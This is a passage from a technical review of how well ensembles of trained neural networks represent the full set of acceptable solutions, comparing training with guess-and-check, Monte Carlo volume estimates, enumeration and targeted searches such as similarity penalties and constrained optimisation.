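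*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the effective learning rate, which depends on the size of each step relative to the weights. Networks generalised quickly across random seeds when their weights were periodically rescaled to their original length, whereas networks whose weight length could change freely needed strong weight decay. These results are compatible if several quantities influence the delay, since changing the initial scale usually changes all of them.

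For sampling, the fact that the delay varies matters more than the uncertainty about its cause. Suppose a researcher trains one ensemble from small initial weights and another from large ones, and stops each run shortly after it reaches the tolerance. The first ensemble may already contain rich solutions while the second still contains lazy ones. Longer training might make the two agree, so a difference between them doesn't prove that large initial weights lead permanently to different solutions. This is an inference from grokking experiments, which usually follow individual learning curves rather than ensembles.

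A fixed number of training steps has the same problem. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models with 35 million to 130 million parameters learned grammatical distinctions on their training examples before they generalised them. On most datasets, the smallest model reached 80% accuracy on held-out examples earlier than the largest. If all the models had stopped training after the same number of steps, some could have generalised and others not.

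*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric picture of the same process. Random initial weights lie on a thin outer shell. Inside it is a shell of solutions that memorise the training data, and inside that is a core of solutions that generalise. Runs that move inwards reach the memorising solutions first.

If this picture is right, a sample drawn uniformly by volume would consist almost entirely of memorising solutions, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. Since an ensemble trained long enough would contain no memorising solutions, short training would match the uniform sample better, even though it gives worse predictions.

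### Which random choices an ensemble includes

Many researchers keep the initial scale and the stopping rule fixed and change only the random seed. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) still found qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings, and grouped them into a handful of types.

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. Training stopped when the error fell below 10⁻⁶ or after 50,000 steps. In every network, a separate group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm, but how the other three rhythms shared neurons varied between networks. All 20 networks used the same initial scale, so the consistent result for the slowest rhythm may depend on that scale.

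A random seed usually controls several sources of randomness. Apicella and colleagues separated three of them: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random neurons during training. For each source, they trained 100 models in which only that source varied, and they trained another 100 in which all three varied. They repeated this on five datasets with four batch sizes.

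The empirical Rashomon set, the part of the acceptable set that training reached, contains the models whose error on held-out data was close enough to the best in their pool:

empirical Rashomon set = { models in the pool with error ≤ lowest error in the pool + ε }

The size of this set can be misleading, because the standard for inclusion depends on the best model in the pool. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, models trained with different initial weights and a batch size of 32 had a mean accuracy of 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With different dropout patterns, the mean was 86.3% and the standard deviation was 0.9 points.

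If these accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models should reach about 90.2% in the first pool and 88.6% in the second. If models pass by scoring within three percentage points of the best in their pool, about 26 would pass in the first pool and 79 in the second. With a fixed cutoff of 86%, about 55 and 63 would pass. Most of the difference in the number of passing models would therefore come from the change in cutoff between pools.

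On the tabular datasets, the sources ranked differently when compared by disagreement. Varying the initial weights usually produced more disagreement, even when fewer of the resulting models passed. Those models also tended to rely on different input features when they made the same prediction. Varying all three sources gave results close to those from varying the initial weights alone.

The choice of random source mattered less on the image datasets. The share of test images on which at least two models disagreed reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, raising the tolerance past a moderate level added more models from the pool but little disagreement.

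An ensemble that varied only the data order would often have understated how much near-optimal models disagree. The ensemble that varied all three sources was also limited, since every run used the same initialisation method and lasted 100 epochs.

### What a changed or unchanged ensemble proves

If a new initialization or stopping rule produces a kind of model that the first ensemble lacked, and the new model is acceptable by the same definition, then the first ensemble was incomplete. This holds even if the new kind is rare or longer training would have removed it.

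In Hazelden and colleagues' experiment on the initial scale, the recurrent weights started ten times as large at g = 10 as at g = 1. If the final weights are also much larger, a weight bound based on ordinary trained networks could exclude the g = 10 networks. Those networks would then be counterexamples to a claim about all networks that perform the tasks, but not to the same claim restricted to networks within the bound.

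When the ensemble doesn't change, the conclusion is weaker, because all the runs may miss the same acceptable models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with augmentation and a weight penalty gave nearly the same test accuracy from both starts, 94.7% and 94.2%. Those runs didn't produce any of the ResNet18 networks that the plain method had already found, which fit the same training images perfectly but reach only 56% test accuracy.

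Even with more initial scales, every run may still miss the same solutions. Qian and Pehlevan penalised similarity to previously trained networks and found solutions that standard training doesn't reach.

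## Trained ensembles compared with other ways of sampling or listing solutions

Changing the initial scale or the stopping rule still yields only models that training can reach. Finding the acceptable models it misses requires a method that samples from a stated distribution or lists them all. Guess-and-check draws complete weight settings at random and keeps those that fit. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through weight space in small random steps, and enumeration lists every acceptable model in a small class.

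### Guess-and-check

Biswas and Fitzgerald screened random threshold neurons by guess-and-check. The models they kept are independent draws from the chosen distribution restricted to the acceptable set, so the expected proportions of different solutions match that restricted distribution.

Guessing weights and keeping the acceptable ones can give a very different sample from training, as it does for the two-weight threshold neuron described earlier. With a tolerance of 0.1, a weight bound of 2 and guesses spread evenly over the allowed weights, about one guess in 46 is acceptable. About 60% of the acceptable guesses have a negative w₁, but training from small weights almost never produces one.

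If 1,000 kept models all share a property, then with 95% confidence, models without it make up less than 0.3% of the acceptable set under the chosen distribution.

The method fails because it needs too many tries. If a classifier chose between two labels at random, it would fit 16 training images once in 65,536 tries and 32 images once in about four billion. With ten classes and 30 images, it would succeed once in 10³⁰ tries. Random networks don't assign labels at random, so their true rates differ, but the number of tries they need still rises steeply with the number of images.

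Random networks compute some functions far more often than others, which can make guess-and-check (drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the training data) predict well. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) derives how many training examples this takes. Suppose a random network computes exactly the true rule with probability p. Networks that do so fit any training set, so at least a fraction p of all guesses is kept. A network that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. On average, the share of these inaccurate networks among those kept is therefore at most 0.9ⁿ/p. If p is one in a million, 175 examples bring that share below 1%, and if p is one in 10¹², 306 examples do.

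### The case that training follows volume

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict well fill far more volume than those that predict badly. Under this volume hypothesis, gradient descent finds good models mainly because most models that fit the data are good. If so, a trained ensemble might resemble a sample drawn in proportion to volume.

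The largest comparison is Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues' *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 threshold neurons and about 1.85 million weights. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits, stopping each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They then recorded the labels each network gave to 100 new images, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched.

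Guess-and-check could never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that an infinitely wide random network produces. They used a formula to update this distribution to account for the training data, then drew a million functions from it.

The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average, compared with 1.61% for the random functions. The 913 functions common to both samples accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. About 10³⁰ labellings of the 100 images are possible, yet a few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. A function's frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations when they used other optimisers and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters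 across an image.

This is the best evidence that training can roughly reproduce the proportions of a random sample. A factor of ten is tiny compared with the full range of probabilities, but a function could still make up 1% of one sample and 5% of the other. About 23,000 of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared among the random draws. The random sample also relies on a formula for infinitely wide networks. As Mingard and colleagues acknowledge, Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they used Monte Carlo to sample networks of finite width.

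Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check itself on LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of digits or photographs, given 2 to 32 training images. The network could fit every training image and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

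That result holds only among networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues computed these losses after rescaling each layer's weights to a common length. In a talk about the work, they said that stochastic gradient descent would do much better than guessing if networks weren't grouped by loss, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the result holds when the loss function changes but disappears in an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Bad solutions exist in ordinary networks too, but random weights rarely produce them. The volume a solution occupies in weight space therefore depends on how the network turns weights into functions, just as replacing w₁ with u² changed how common a nearly absent connection was. A guess-and-check sample has the right proportions only for the parametrisation and distribution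 that the researcher chose.

### Evidence for a separate effect of the optimiser

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the LeNet experiment with different initial weights. They collected 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 guessed ones, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and the guessed ones 82.8%. With standard initial weights, which are smaller in layers with more inputs, the trained networks' average rose to 96.3%, while the guessed networks' average stayed about the same.

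The scale of the weights can't affect how the guessed networks classify images. Multiplying all the weights in a layer of threshold neurons by a positive number multiplies the outputs but doesn't change which class gets the higher score. Training does depend on scale because large outputs weaken the training signal, as in Truong's grokking experiments. Once a network with large weights classifies every image correctly, training effectively ends while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training images.

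Whether training seemed to sample solutions in proportion to their volume depended on the scale of the initial weights. When the weights started large, training did little more than correct the errors of a random network, and its average accuracy matched that of random networks that fit the training data. Training from smaller weights gave results far from those of random fitting networks.

Peleg and Hein also started training from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training raised test accuracy in almost all cases. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions training tends to reach occupy a small volume among those that fit the training data.

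Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three architectures. Wider trained networks predicted better, but width barely changed the accuracy of guessed networks or the chance that a guess fitted the data. Greater depth made guessed networks worse, and it made trained networks worse or left them the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm of depth to the architecture. When they trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted all of them and generalised well, so it has good weight settings that training on a few images doesn't find.

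*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that, in matrix factorisation, guess-and-check generalises worse than gradient descent when the matrices are wide enough. It also proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices become wider and better as their number grows.

A two-by-two table shows how width can hurt. Suppose three entries are 1 and the fourth is missing. If the two factors have width 1, the table has rank 1, so the missing entry must be 1. If the factors are random and very wide, the four entries are nearly independent, so fitting the three known entries leaves the fourth random and centred on 0. Gradient descent from small weights favours low rank, so it fills in a value close to 1 even when the factors are wide.

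### Measuring volume with a random walk

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the computation that guessing requires by starting from a model that already fits. It repeatedly proposes a small random change, with each change as likely as its reverse. To sample the set of acceptable models uniformly, it accepts every proposal that stays inside the set and otherwise counts the current model again. If these steps can connect any two acceptable models, the share of time the walk spends in a region approaches that region's share of the set's volume.

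The walk can miss solutions without any visible sign. Suppose a network with weights u and v has output uv, which must be within 0.1 of 1. Its solutions form two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The branches are 2.68 apart at their closest, so a walk with shorter steps never leaves the branch where it starts. Both branches compute the same functions here, but in larger networks a walk can miss a branch that computes different functions.

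*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used related methods from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of networks at each combination of training loss and test performance. Across four tasks, the most common networks by volume generally predicted better than those stochastic gradient descent found. The published version (2026) reports a stronger advantage in narrower networks.

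This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein had trained on at most 32 images, and Yang and colleagues on far more. Pakman and colleagues filled part of the gap with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Their networks had 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each either +1 or −1, so volume was a count of weight settings.

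They counted with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that learns to avoid what it has already seen. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, usually between three and nine. It keeps an estimate g of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a move with probability

min(1, g(current combination) / g(proposed combination))

Each visit raises the estimate for the combination visited, which makes the walk less likely to return to it. If one combination contains 1,000 times as many settings as another, the walk spends equal time on both only once its estimate for the first is 1,000 times as high. The algorithm then repeats the process with smaller updates to make the estimates more precise. For the two larger training sets, this took between 274 and 645 hours per network.

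The table gives test accuracies for the base network. The "random" column gives the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training images. The other two columns give accuracies for networks found by gradient-based training, one using all the images at each step and the other using small batches.

| Dataset and training images | Random | All images | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
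| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all three architectures and both datasets, training gave a smaller advantage at 600 images than at 30, though in some cases the advantage grew slightly between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

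The gap shrinks with more training images, but this doesn't show that it closes, since training was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points at 600 images. The result also depends on how the gap is measured, because both methods improve with more data. With 30 training images of digits, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained on all images at once, and with 600 they made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio fell. The training method was also unusual because the weights had to be binary, and Pakman and colleagues did not vary the initial scale.

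Studies disagree about the effect of width. Pakman and colleagues found that wider random networks predicted slightly better in five of six comparisons, Peleg and Hein saw little change, and Alexander and colleagues proved that prediction gets worse with width in matrix factorisation. The effect seems to depend on the architecture and the data.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies volume estimates to grokking and reports that gradient-based training can trap networks in solutions that generalise badly, although the solutions most common by volume generalise better. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' geometric picture, in which a uniform sample would consist almost entirely of memorising solutions. The glass-relaxation paper's optimiser, based on the Wang–Landau method, removed the delay before generalisation and found generalising solutions with large weights, so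 such solutions are not confined to a core of small weights.

Measuring the volume of a region around one trained network takes less computation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) considers two such regions, one where the loss stays low and a stricter one where the outputs stay nearly the same. A region's volume indicates how likely a random draw is to land in it, but gives no information about regions that training never reached.

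### Why equal accuracy does not show equal coverage

Most of the volume dispute concerns average test accuracy, which is a poor measure of coverage. There are 4,950 ways to misclassify exactly two of 100 test images. An ensemble whose members all misclassify the same two images has the same average accuracy as one that includes all 4,950 ways.

Mingard and colleagues found a less extreme case in practice when they drew ten million functions from the neural tangent kernel, a formula for lazy training of an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. The average error was 1.69%, compared with 1.61% for the random functions and 1.88% for the ordinarily trained networks. But some functions never appeared in these draws, and they made up 34% of the trained networks and 22.5% of the random sample.

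Peleg and Hein's networks trained from large initial weights matched the networks found by random guessing in average accuracy, but more of them had a decision boundary very close to the training images.

A difference in accuracy is more informative than a match. With standard initial weights, Peleg and Hein's trained networks were on average 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the guessed ones. Since accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, matching the guessed sample's distribution of accuracies would require replacing at least 13.5% of the trained ensemble. If solutions should appear in proportion to their volume, the trained ensemble's proportions are therefore wrong by at least that much. The averages don't show whether training never reaches the less accurate networks or only reaches them less often.

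Comparing whole functions, as Mingard and colleagues did, is a stronger test, but it works only for common functions. A sample of a million will probably miss any particular function whose probability is far below one in a million, and nearly all of the 10³⁰ possible labellings are that rare.

### Typical solutions and those that a loss selects

Monte Carlo sampling requires a distribution, and the usual choice doesn't weight all acceptable models equally. Suppose a classifier is acceptable if it makes no training errors. In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) call a solution typical if it is drawn uniformly from all such classifiers. Training instead minimises the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to the correct answers.

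Monte Carlo with this loss targets a distribution of the same form as Bauer and colleagues' noisy gradient descent does. That distribution combines a factor e^(−loss/T), where T is the temperature, with a preference for small weights. For one training example with score Δ, positive when the answer is correct, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−Δ)). At T = 0.02, the factor is about 180 million times as large for a score of 1 as for a score just above zero, although both answers are correct. Solutions that classify every example by a wide margin can therefore dominate the sample even if they make up a small fraction of all solutions by volume.

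Zambon and colleagues analyzed a network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden neuron sees its own part of the input and only the first-layer weights can change. The inputs and labels were random. They calculated the training error along direct paths between two solutions, holding the length of the weight vector fixed, for very large networks with a tenth as many examples as weights.

Errors appear on the path between two typical solutions as soon as one leaves either end, but there are none between two solutions with wide enough margins. Solutions with very wide margins connect without errors even to typical ones, so Zambon and colleagues describe the set of solutions as star-shaped, with wide-margin solutions at the centre. Monte Carlo with cross-entropy at low temperature returns models from deep within this centre. Even if it sampled perfectly, it would therefore misrepresent the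 set of classifiers with no training errors, because it would be sampling a different distribution.

The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics and assumes that the solutions don't split into a hierarchy of separate clusters. In simulations at low temperature with 200 examples and 1,000 weights, the direct paths between sampled models had no barrier in the middle, as the theory predicts.

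With 1,800 examples, close to the most that gradient descent could fit, the Monte Carlo walks failed to mix. Zambon and colleagues started the walks from solutions that gradient descent had found, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between weight vectors. At low temperature, models from the same walk had a similarity near 1, while models from different walks had a similarity of about 0.63, because each walk had stayed near its starting point. An ensemble from such walks would mostly reproduce the solutions that gradient descent had found, so it could not serve as an independent reference.

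The trained solutions were not truly isolated. Zambon and colleagues ran pairs of walks that were discouraged from moving apart, and found winding routes between the solutions with no training errors along the way. Ordinary Monte Carlo could in principle have followed the same routes but did not find them. Experiments with about 820 photographs of cats and dogs gave similar results.

With only 200 examples, models from the same walk were no more alike than models from different walks, so the starting point no longer mattered. This comparison is a useful check on mixing, but it can't detect a region that every walk misses. Such a miss is more likely when all the walks start from trained networks.

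### Listing every model

Enumeration doesn't require a distribution to sample from or a convergence check. If the list of acceptable models is complete, a claim holds for all of them exactly when it holds for every model on the list.

Small decision trees make this possible. A decision tree tests features of the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the input has three yes-or-no features, the correct answer is yes when at least two of them are yes, and the data contain each of the eight possible inputs once. No branch may test more than two features or test the same feature twice, and the two outcomes of a test may not both lead directly to the same answer.

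Of the 104 such trees, 27 make two errors and none makes fewer. With a tolerance of two errors, these 27 trees are the whole acceptable set, and they compute 15 different functions.

A common way to train a tree is to add one question at a time, always picking the one that removes the most errors, and to stop when no question helps. In this example, the first question reduces the errors from four to two, and no second question reduces them further. Repeated training with random tie-breaking finds three trees, each using a single feature. The other 24 acceptable trees use two or three features, so a reader who looked only at the ensemble would wrongly conclude that every acceptable tree uses one.

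Even a uniform sampler would need about 105 accepted trees on average to find all 27. The trees have no continuous weights to adjust, so these comparisons test sampling in general rather than gradient descent.

With 100 features, there are about four million trees with at most two questions per branch and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ with at most three, so practical methods rule out whole groups of trees at once. In the example, a tree that starts with the first feature and predicts yes whenever that feature is no makes three errors on that branch alone, so a method can discard every tree that begins this way without examining the other branch.

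*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search discrete sets of models in this way, including methods for exploring Rashomon sets. Unlike gradient descent, such methods can prove that no better model exists, or that no model violates a stated condition. Many of them use solvers that have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. One specialised method searches for the best sparse linear model among up to 100,000 features, though finding one best model is easier than listing all the good ones.

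Vidal and Ferry still call scale an important challenge, and listing every solution is far from feasible for neural networks. Each weight in the smallest of Pakman and colleagues' networks has only two possible values, yet the number of ways to set all the weights has almost 23,000 digits. Restricting the list to a smaller class of models makes it manageable, but the result then holds only for that class.

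## Deliberate searches for solutions that training misses

Someone who doubts a claim about all acceptable models can look directly for the one exception that would refute it.

The threshold neuron from earlier sections must output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). Training it from small weights almost never produces a negative w₁, so more runs are unlikely to show whether w₁ can be negative. A search designed to test the claim that w₁ is always positive can find a counterexample in ten steps. It starts at a trained neuron with weights (0.45, 0.45) and repeatedly lowers w₁ by 0.05 while raising w₂ by 0.05. The output for (1, 1) stays at 0.9, within a tolerance of 0.1, and the output for (1, −1) stays at 0. After the tenth step the weights are (−0.05, 0.95), which refutes the claim.

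### Penalising similarity to earlier networks

In a network with thousands of weights, it is seldom obvious which changes lead to a different kind of solution. Qian and Pehlevan used training to find such changes, adding a penalty for resembling a network they had already trained.

The 40 ordinary networks, which started at g = 0.01, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, had learned context-dependent integration, in which a cue determines which of two noisy signals the network adds up. All 40 stored the total on a line attractor, a line of activity states that persist without input, with a separate line for each context. The activity of one network predicted the activity of another almost perfectly. This similarity does not show that the task requires a line attractor.

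They then took an ordinary network as a reference and trained a new one, starting at g = 1, to minimise

task error + λS, with λ = 0.05

The similarity S is

S = 1 − min_M ‖R_new M − R_ref‖² / ‖R_ref‖²

where R_new and R_ref list the activity of every neuron at every moment of the same trials, and M can be any matrix. S is 1 if weighted sums of the new network's activity reproduce the reference network's activity exactly, and 0 if they reproduce none of it. A third network pays the same cost for resembling either of the first two, and so on. Before computing S, Qian and Pehlevan remove the part of the activity that reaches the output, since any two networks that give the same answers must share it.

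The direction of the comparison matters, and S measures how well the new activity predicts the reference activity. Suppose the reference network carries one signal with a mean square of 1, and the new network copies that signal and adds unrelated fluctuations with a total mean square of 99. The reference activity predicts only 1% of the new activity, so a penalty on that prediction would treat the copy as almost entirely new. The new activity still predicts 100% of the reference activity, so S stays at 1 and the copy earns no reward. Qian and Pehlevan show that two other popular similarity measures have the same loophole as predicting the new activity from the reference activity.

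With the penalty, training found a different kind of solution on each of the three tasks tested. In the flip-flop task, the network receives occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and must output the sign of the latest pulse on each. In the angle task, it must report an angle some time after the stimulus disappears.

| Task | Ordinary networks | First penalised network | Second penalised network |
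|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | A line of persistent states for each context | Oscillations whose shape depends on the context | Much faster oscillations |
| Flip-flop | A stable state for each of the eight outputs | No stable state for any output | A fixed point for each output, none of them stable |
| Remembering an angle | A ring of persistent states | Rotating activity that carries the angle with it | Oscillations, with poor performance |

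A linear formula could predict the current context from the activity of the ordinary integration networks, but only a nonlinear formula could do this with similar accuracy for the first penalised network.

To check that these networks had not learned a disguised version of the ordinary solution, Qian and Pehlevan tested them under conditions that were rare or absent in training. On integration, the second penalised network did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the input was very noisy, and it stayed accurate on longer trials. It also did moderately better on the flip-flop task at high noise. On the angle task, the first penalised network was significantly better when both the noise and the share of time spent remembering were high, and significantly worse when the remembering period was short.

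Under the conditions used in training, the ordinary networks usually performed better than the penalised ones, so what the counterexamples refute depends on how much task error is acceptable. Since S cannot exceed 1, the penalty never adds more than 0.05 to the loss, and a completely dissimilar network has a lower loss than a perfect copy as long as its task error stays below 0.05. The method doesn't enforce a tolerance, so anyone with one in mind needs to check each new network against it. The penalised flip-flop networks had small but visible flaws in their output, so a strict tolerance might exclude them.

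Qian and Pehlevan located fixed points with a numerical search, which could have missed some, so there is some doubt about what the new networks lack. Better evidence that the penalised integration networks lack a line attractor is that their activity kept oscillating and did not move along any line of slow or fixed points. If the tolerance admits these networks, one of them is enough to show that the task can be done without a line attractor, but two networks per task don't show how common such solutions are.

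### Building networks from the task's equations

If the mathematics of a task is simple enough, researchers can construct the missing solutions. Pagan and colleagues did this for the rat task described at the start, in which rats must judge sounds by location or by pitch. Their 1,000 trained networks had clustered near one of three basic solutions.

A circuit of two neurons shows where the three come from. The first neuron stores the evidence so far. The activity of the second fades after each sound, and while it fades it feeds into the first with strength s. If a sound adds i₁ to the first neuron and i₂ to the second, the stored total eventually changes by

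i₁ + s·i₂

A sound should change the total when its feature is relevant and leave it alone otherwise. Writing Δ for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average, the difference in effect is

Δi₁ + s̄·Δi₂ + ī₂·Δs

Each term is a way to solve the task. With s = 1, the circuit can receive i₁ = 1 in the relevant context and 0 in the other (direct input modulation), or do the same with i₂ (indirect input modulation). It can also receive i₂ = 1 in both contexts and switch s from 1 to 0 (selection vector modulation). Pagan and colleagues, who use these names, derive the same decomposition for networks of any size and place each network inside a triangle according to the shares of the three terms. In a trained network the weights are fixed, so the context cue makes these changes by moving neurons to steeper or flatter parts of their response curves.

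Pagan and colleagues built networks that training had not produced. They started from trained networks and used formulas relating the weights to the dynamics near the fixed points to engineer new ones at any chosen position in the triangle. The engineered networks performed the task, and their averaged activity qualitatively resembled recordings from rats and monkeys. The recordings were therefore compatible with every position in the triangle, not only with the trained solution they had seemed to support.

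The position affects how quickly context changes a sound's effect on the stored total, and experiments can measure this speed. With direct input modulation, the effect differs between the two contexts from the moment the sound arrives, whereas in the other two solutions the difference builds up as the second neuron's activity fades. In seven recorded rats, the speed varied widely between animals, and even between the two features in the same animal. It also correlated with how the rats weighted early and late sounds in their choices (−0.73, in the direction the theory predicts). The method couldn't separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, but the rats appear to vary along a dimension where most of the trained networks are at one end.

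Pagan and colleagues trained all 1,000 networks from the same initial scale, with recurrent weights of standard deviation 0.8/√N, so a different scale might have produced a wider range of solutions. Earlier researchers had also approximated the dynamics in a way that made every network appear to use selection vector modulation alone, so no search using that measure could have found an exception.

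The triangle doesn't contain every acceptable solution either. Its derivation assumes that evidence accumulates along a line attractor that points in the same direction in both contexts. Qian and Pehlevan's oscillating networks solve a closely related task without a line attractor, so they lie outside the triangle. A construction from equations covers all the solutions that satisfy its assumptions, but a search that doesn't make those assumptions can find others.

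### Asking for low activity

Another way to leave the region that training favours is to optimise for something that training ignores. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, the same two researchers returned to the linear network that must reproduce a pulse after a delay τ. Ordinary training from small weights gives a network with recurrent weights of rank 1. They instead looked for the network that minimises

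total squared activity + λ × (squared recurrent and input weights)

among those that recall the pulse exactly. They fixed the length of the output weights at 1, because otherwise a network could make its activity as small as it liked by amplifying the output.

When λ is large, keeping the weights small matters most, and the best network has rank 1, as in ordinary training. When λ is small, the best networks resemble a chain in which the signal passes from neuron to neuron and grows at each step, so activity is tiny for most of the delay and peaks near recall.

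The savings can be large. A network that keeps the signal in a single direction, with its input, recurrent and output weights all aligned, has activity

e^(2(1 − w)τ) / (2(1 − w))

for a pulse of size 1, where w is the strength of the recurrence. This is lowest at w = 1 − 1/(2τ), where it equals about 2.7τ. A chain of N neurons can bring it down to about πτ/N, and no network of N neurons can go below τ/N. With 100 neurons, the chain needs about 0.03τ, nearly 90 times less than the best aligned network.

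The chain needs large weights to do this. In a simplified model, a chain of length m has an activity penalty proportional to τ/m and a squared weight norm proportional to m³/τ². The best chain length is then proportional to τ^(3/4)/λ^(1/4), so it doubles when λ falls by a factor of 16. Numerical optimisation confirmed that the rank of the recurrent weights rises steadily as λ falls.

Networks of tanh neurons behaved similarly when they had to remember whether a stimulus was +1 or −1. With a large penalty on weights, they stored the answer in two stable states, the solution that trained networks usually find. Below a critical value of λ, those stable states disappeared and the networks relied on brief, precisely timed activity.

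### Optimising the property itself

The similarity penalty and the activity cost lead to different solutions, but neither is aimed at a particular claim. If the claim concerns a number that one can compute for each model, such as a single weight, the most direct test is to find its smallest and largest values over the acceptable set:

minimise or maximise h(w), subject to error(w) ≤ ε and ‖w‖ ≤ W

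A claim that h is always positive is true exactly when its minimum is above zero.

For the threshold neuron with ε = 0.1 and W = 2, w₁ ranges from −0.89 to 0.57 across the acceptable models. In an ensemble trained from σ = 0.1 and stopped at the tolerance, nearly every w₁ lies between about 0.2 and 0.5, and none reaches either end of the full range.

Statisticians use the same idea in a profile likelihood. They fix one quantity at a trial value, refit everything else and keep the value if the fit is still good enough. With w₁ fixed at 0.55 in the threshold neuron, the best w₂ is 0.5 and the error is 0.07, so 0.55 is in the range. At w₁ = 0.6 the lowest possible error is 0.14, so 0.6 is outside the range.

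Biswas and colleagues use optimisation to find the weight bound below which a connection between threshold neurons is certain. This critical bound is the length of the shortest solution without the connection.

They illustrate this with a neuron that has two inputs. It must respond with 1 to the pattern (−½, ½) and stay silent for (4/5, 3/5), so its weights satisfy

−w₁/2 + w₂/2 = 1 and 4w₁/5 + 3w₂/5 ≤ 0

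The equation gives w₂ = w₁ + 2. Substituting this into the inequality gives w₁ ≤ −6/7. The exact solutions therefore form a half-line from (−6/7, 8/7) along which both weights decrease.

The shortest solution is (−1, 1), with length √2, so there are no solutions if the bound W is below about 1.41. As W grows, w₂ can get smaller, and it first reaches zero at (−2, 0), which has length 2. The critical bound for the second connection is therefore 2, and below it that connection excites the neuron in every solution. If W is 2.5, w₂ can be as low as −0.46. The first connection has no critical bound, because w₁ is never above −6/7, so it inhibits the neuron in every solution, however large the weights are.

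Successful training runs from small weights end near (−1, 1). At σ = 0.1, fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ would reach w₂ ≤ 0, so both connections would look equally certain in a sample of these runs. But the optimisation shows that one is certain only under a stated bound.

The same calculation can test whether at least one of several connections must exist, by setting all of them to zero and finding the shortest remaining solution. To predict whether the neuron will respond to a new input, one finds the shortest solution that makes its summed input exactly zero. For the new input (−0.2, 0.8), that solution has length 2.75, so any neuron with a shorter weight vector must respond. Biswas and colleagues can also replace the length of the weight vector with other quadratic costs, such as the distance from a set of measured connections.

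In machine learning, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply this approach to how much a model depends on an input variable. They define model reliance as

error after scrambling the variable / ordinary error

Scrambling replaces the variable's values with values from unrelated cases. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles its error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio among all models that predict nearly as well as a reference model.

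Suppose two inputs are identical with variance 1, and the outcome equals their shared value plus independent noise of variance 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 predict equally well. Scrambling the first input raises the squared error from 1 to 1 + 2w₁². If the weight vector has length at most 1, model reliance therefore ranges from 1 at (0, 1) to 3 at (1, 0). Training from small weights ends near (½, ½) every time, where model reliance is 1.5. An ensemble of such runs would suggest that every good model makes moderate use of the first input, although some good models don't use it at all and others use only that input.

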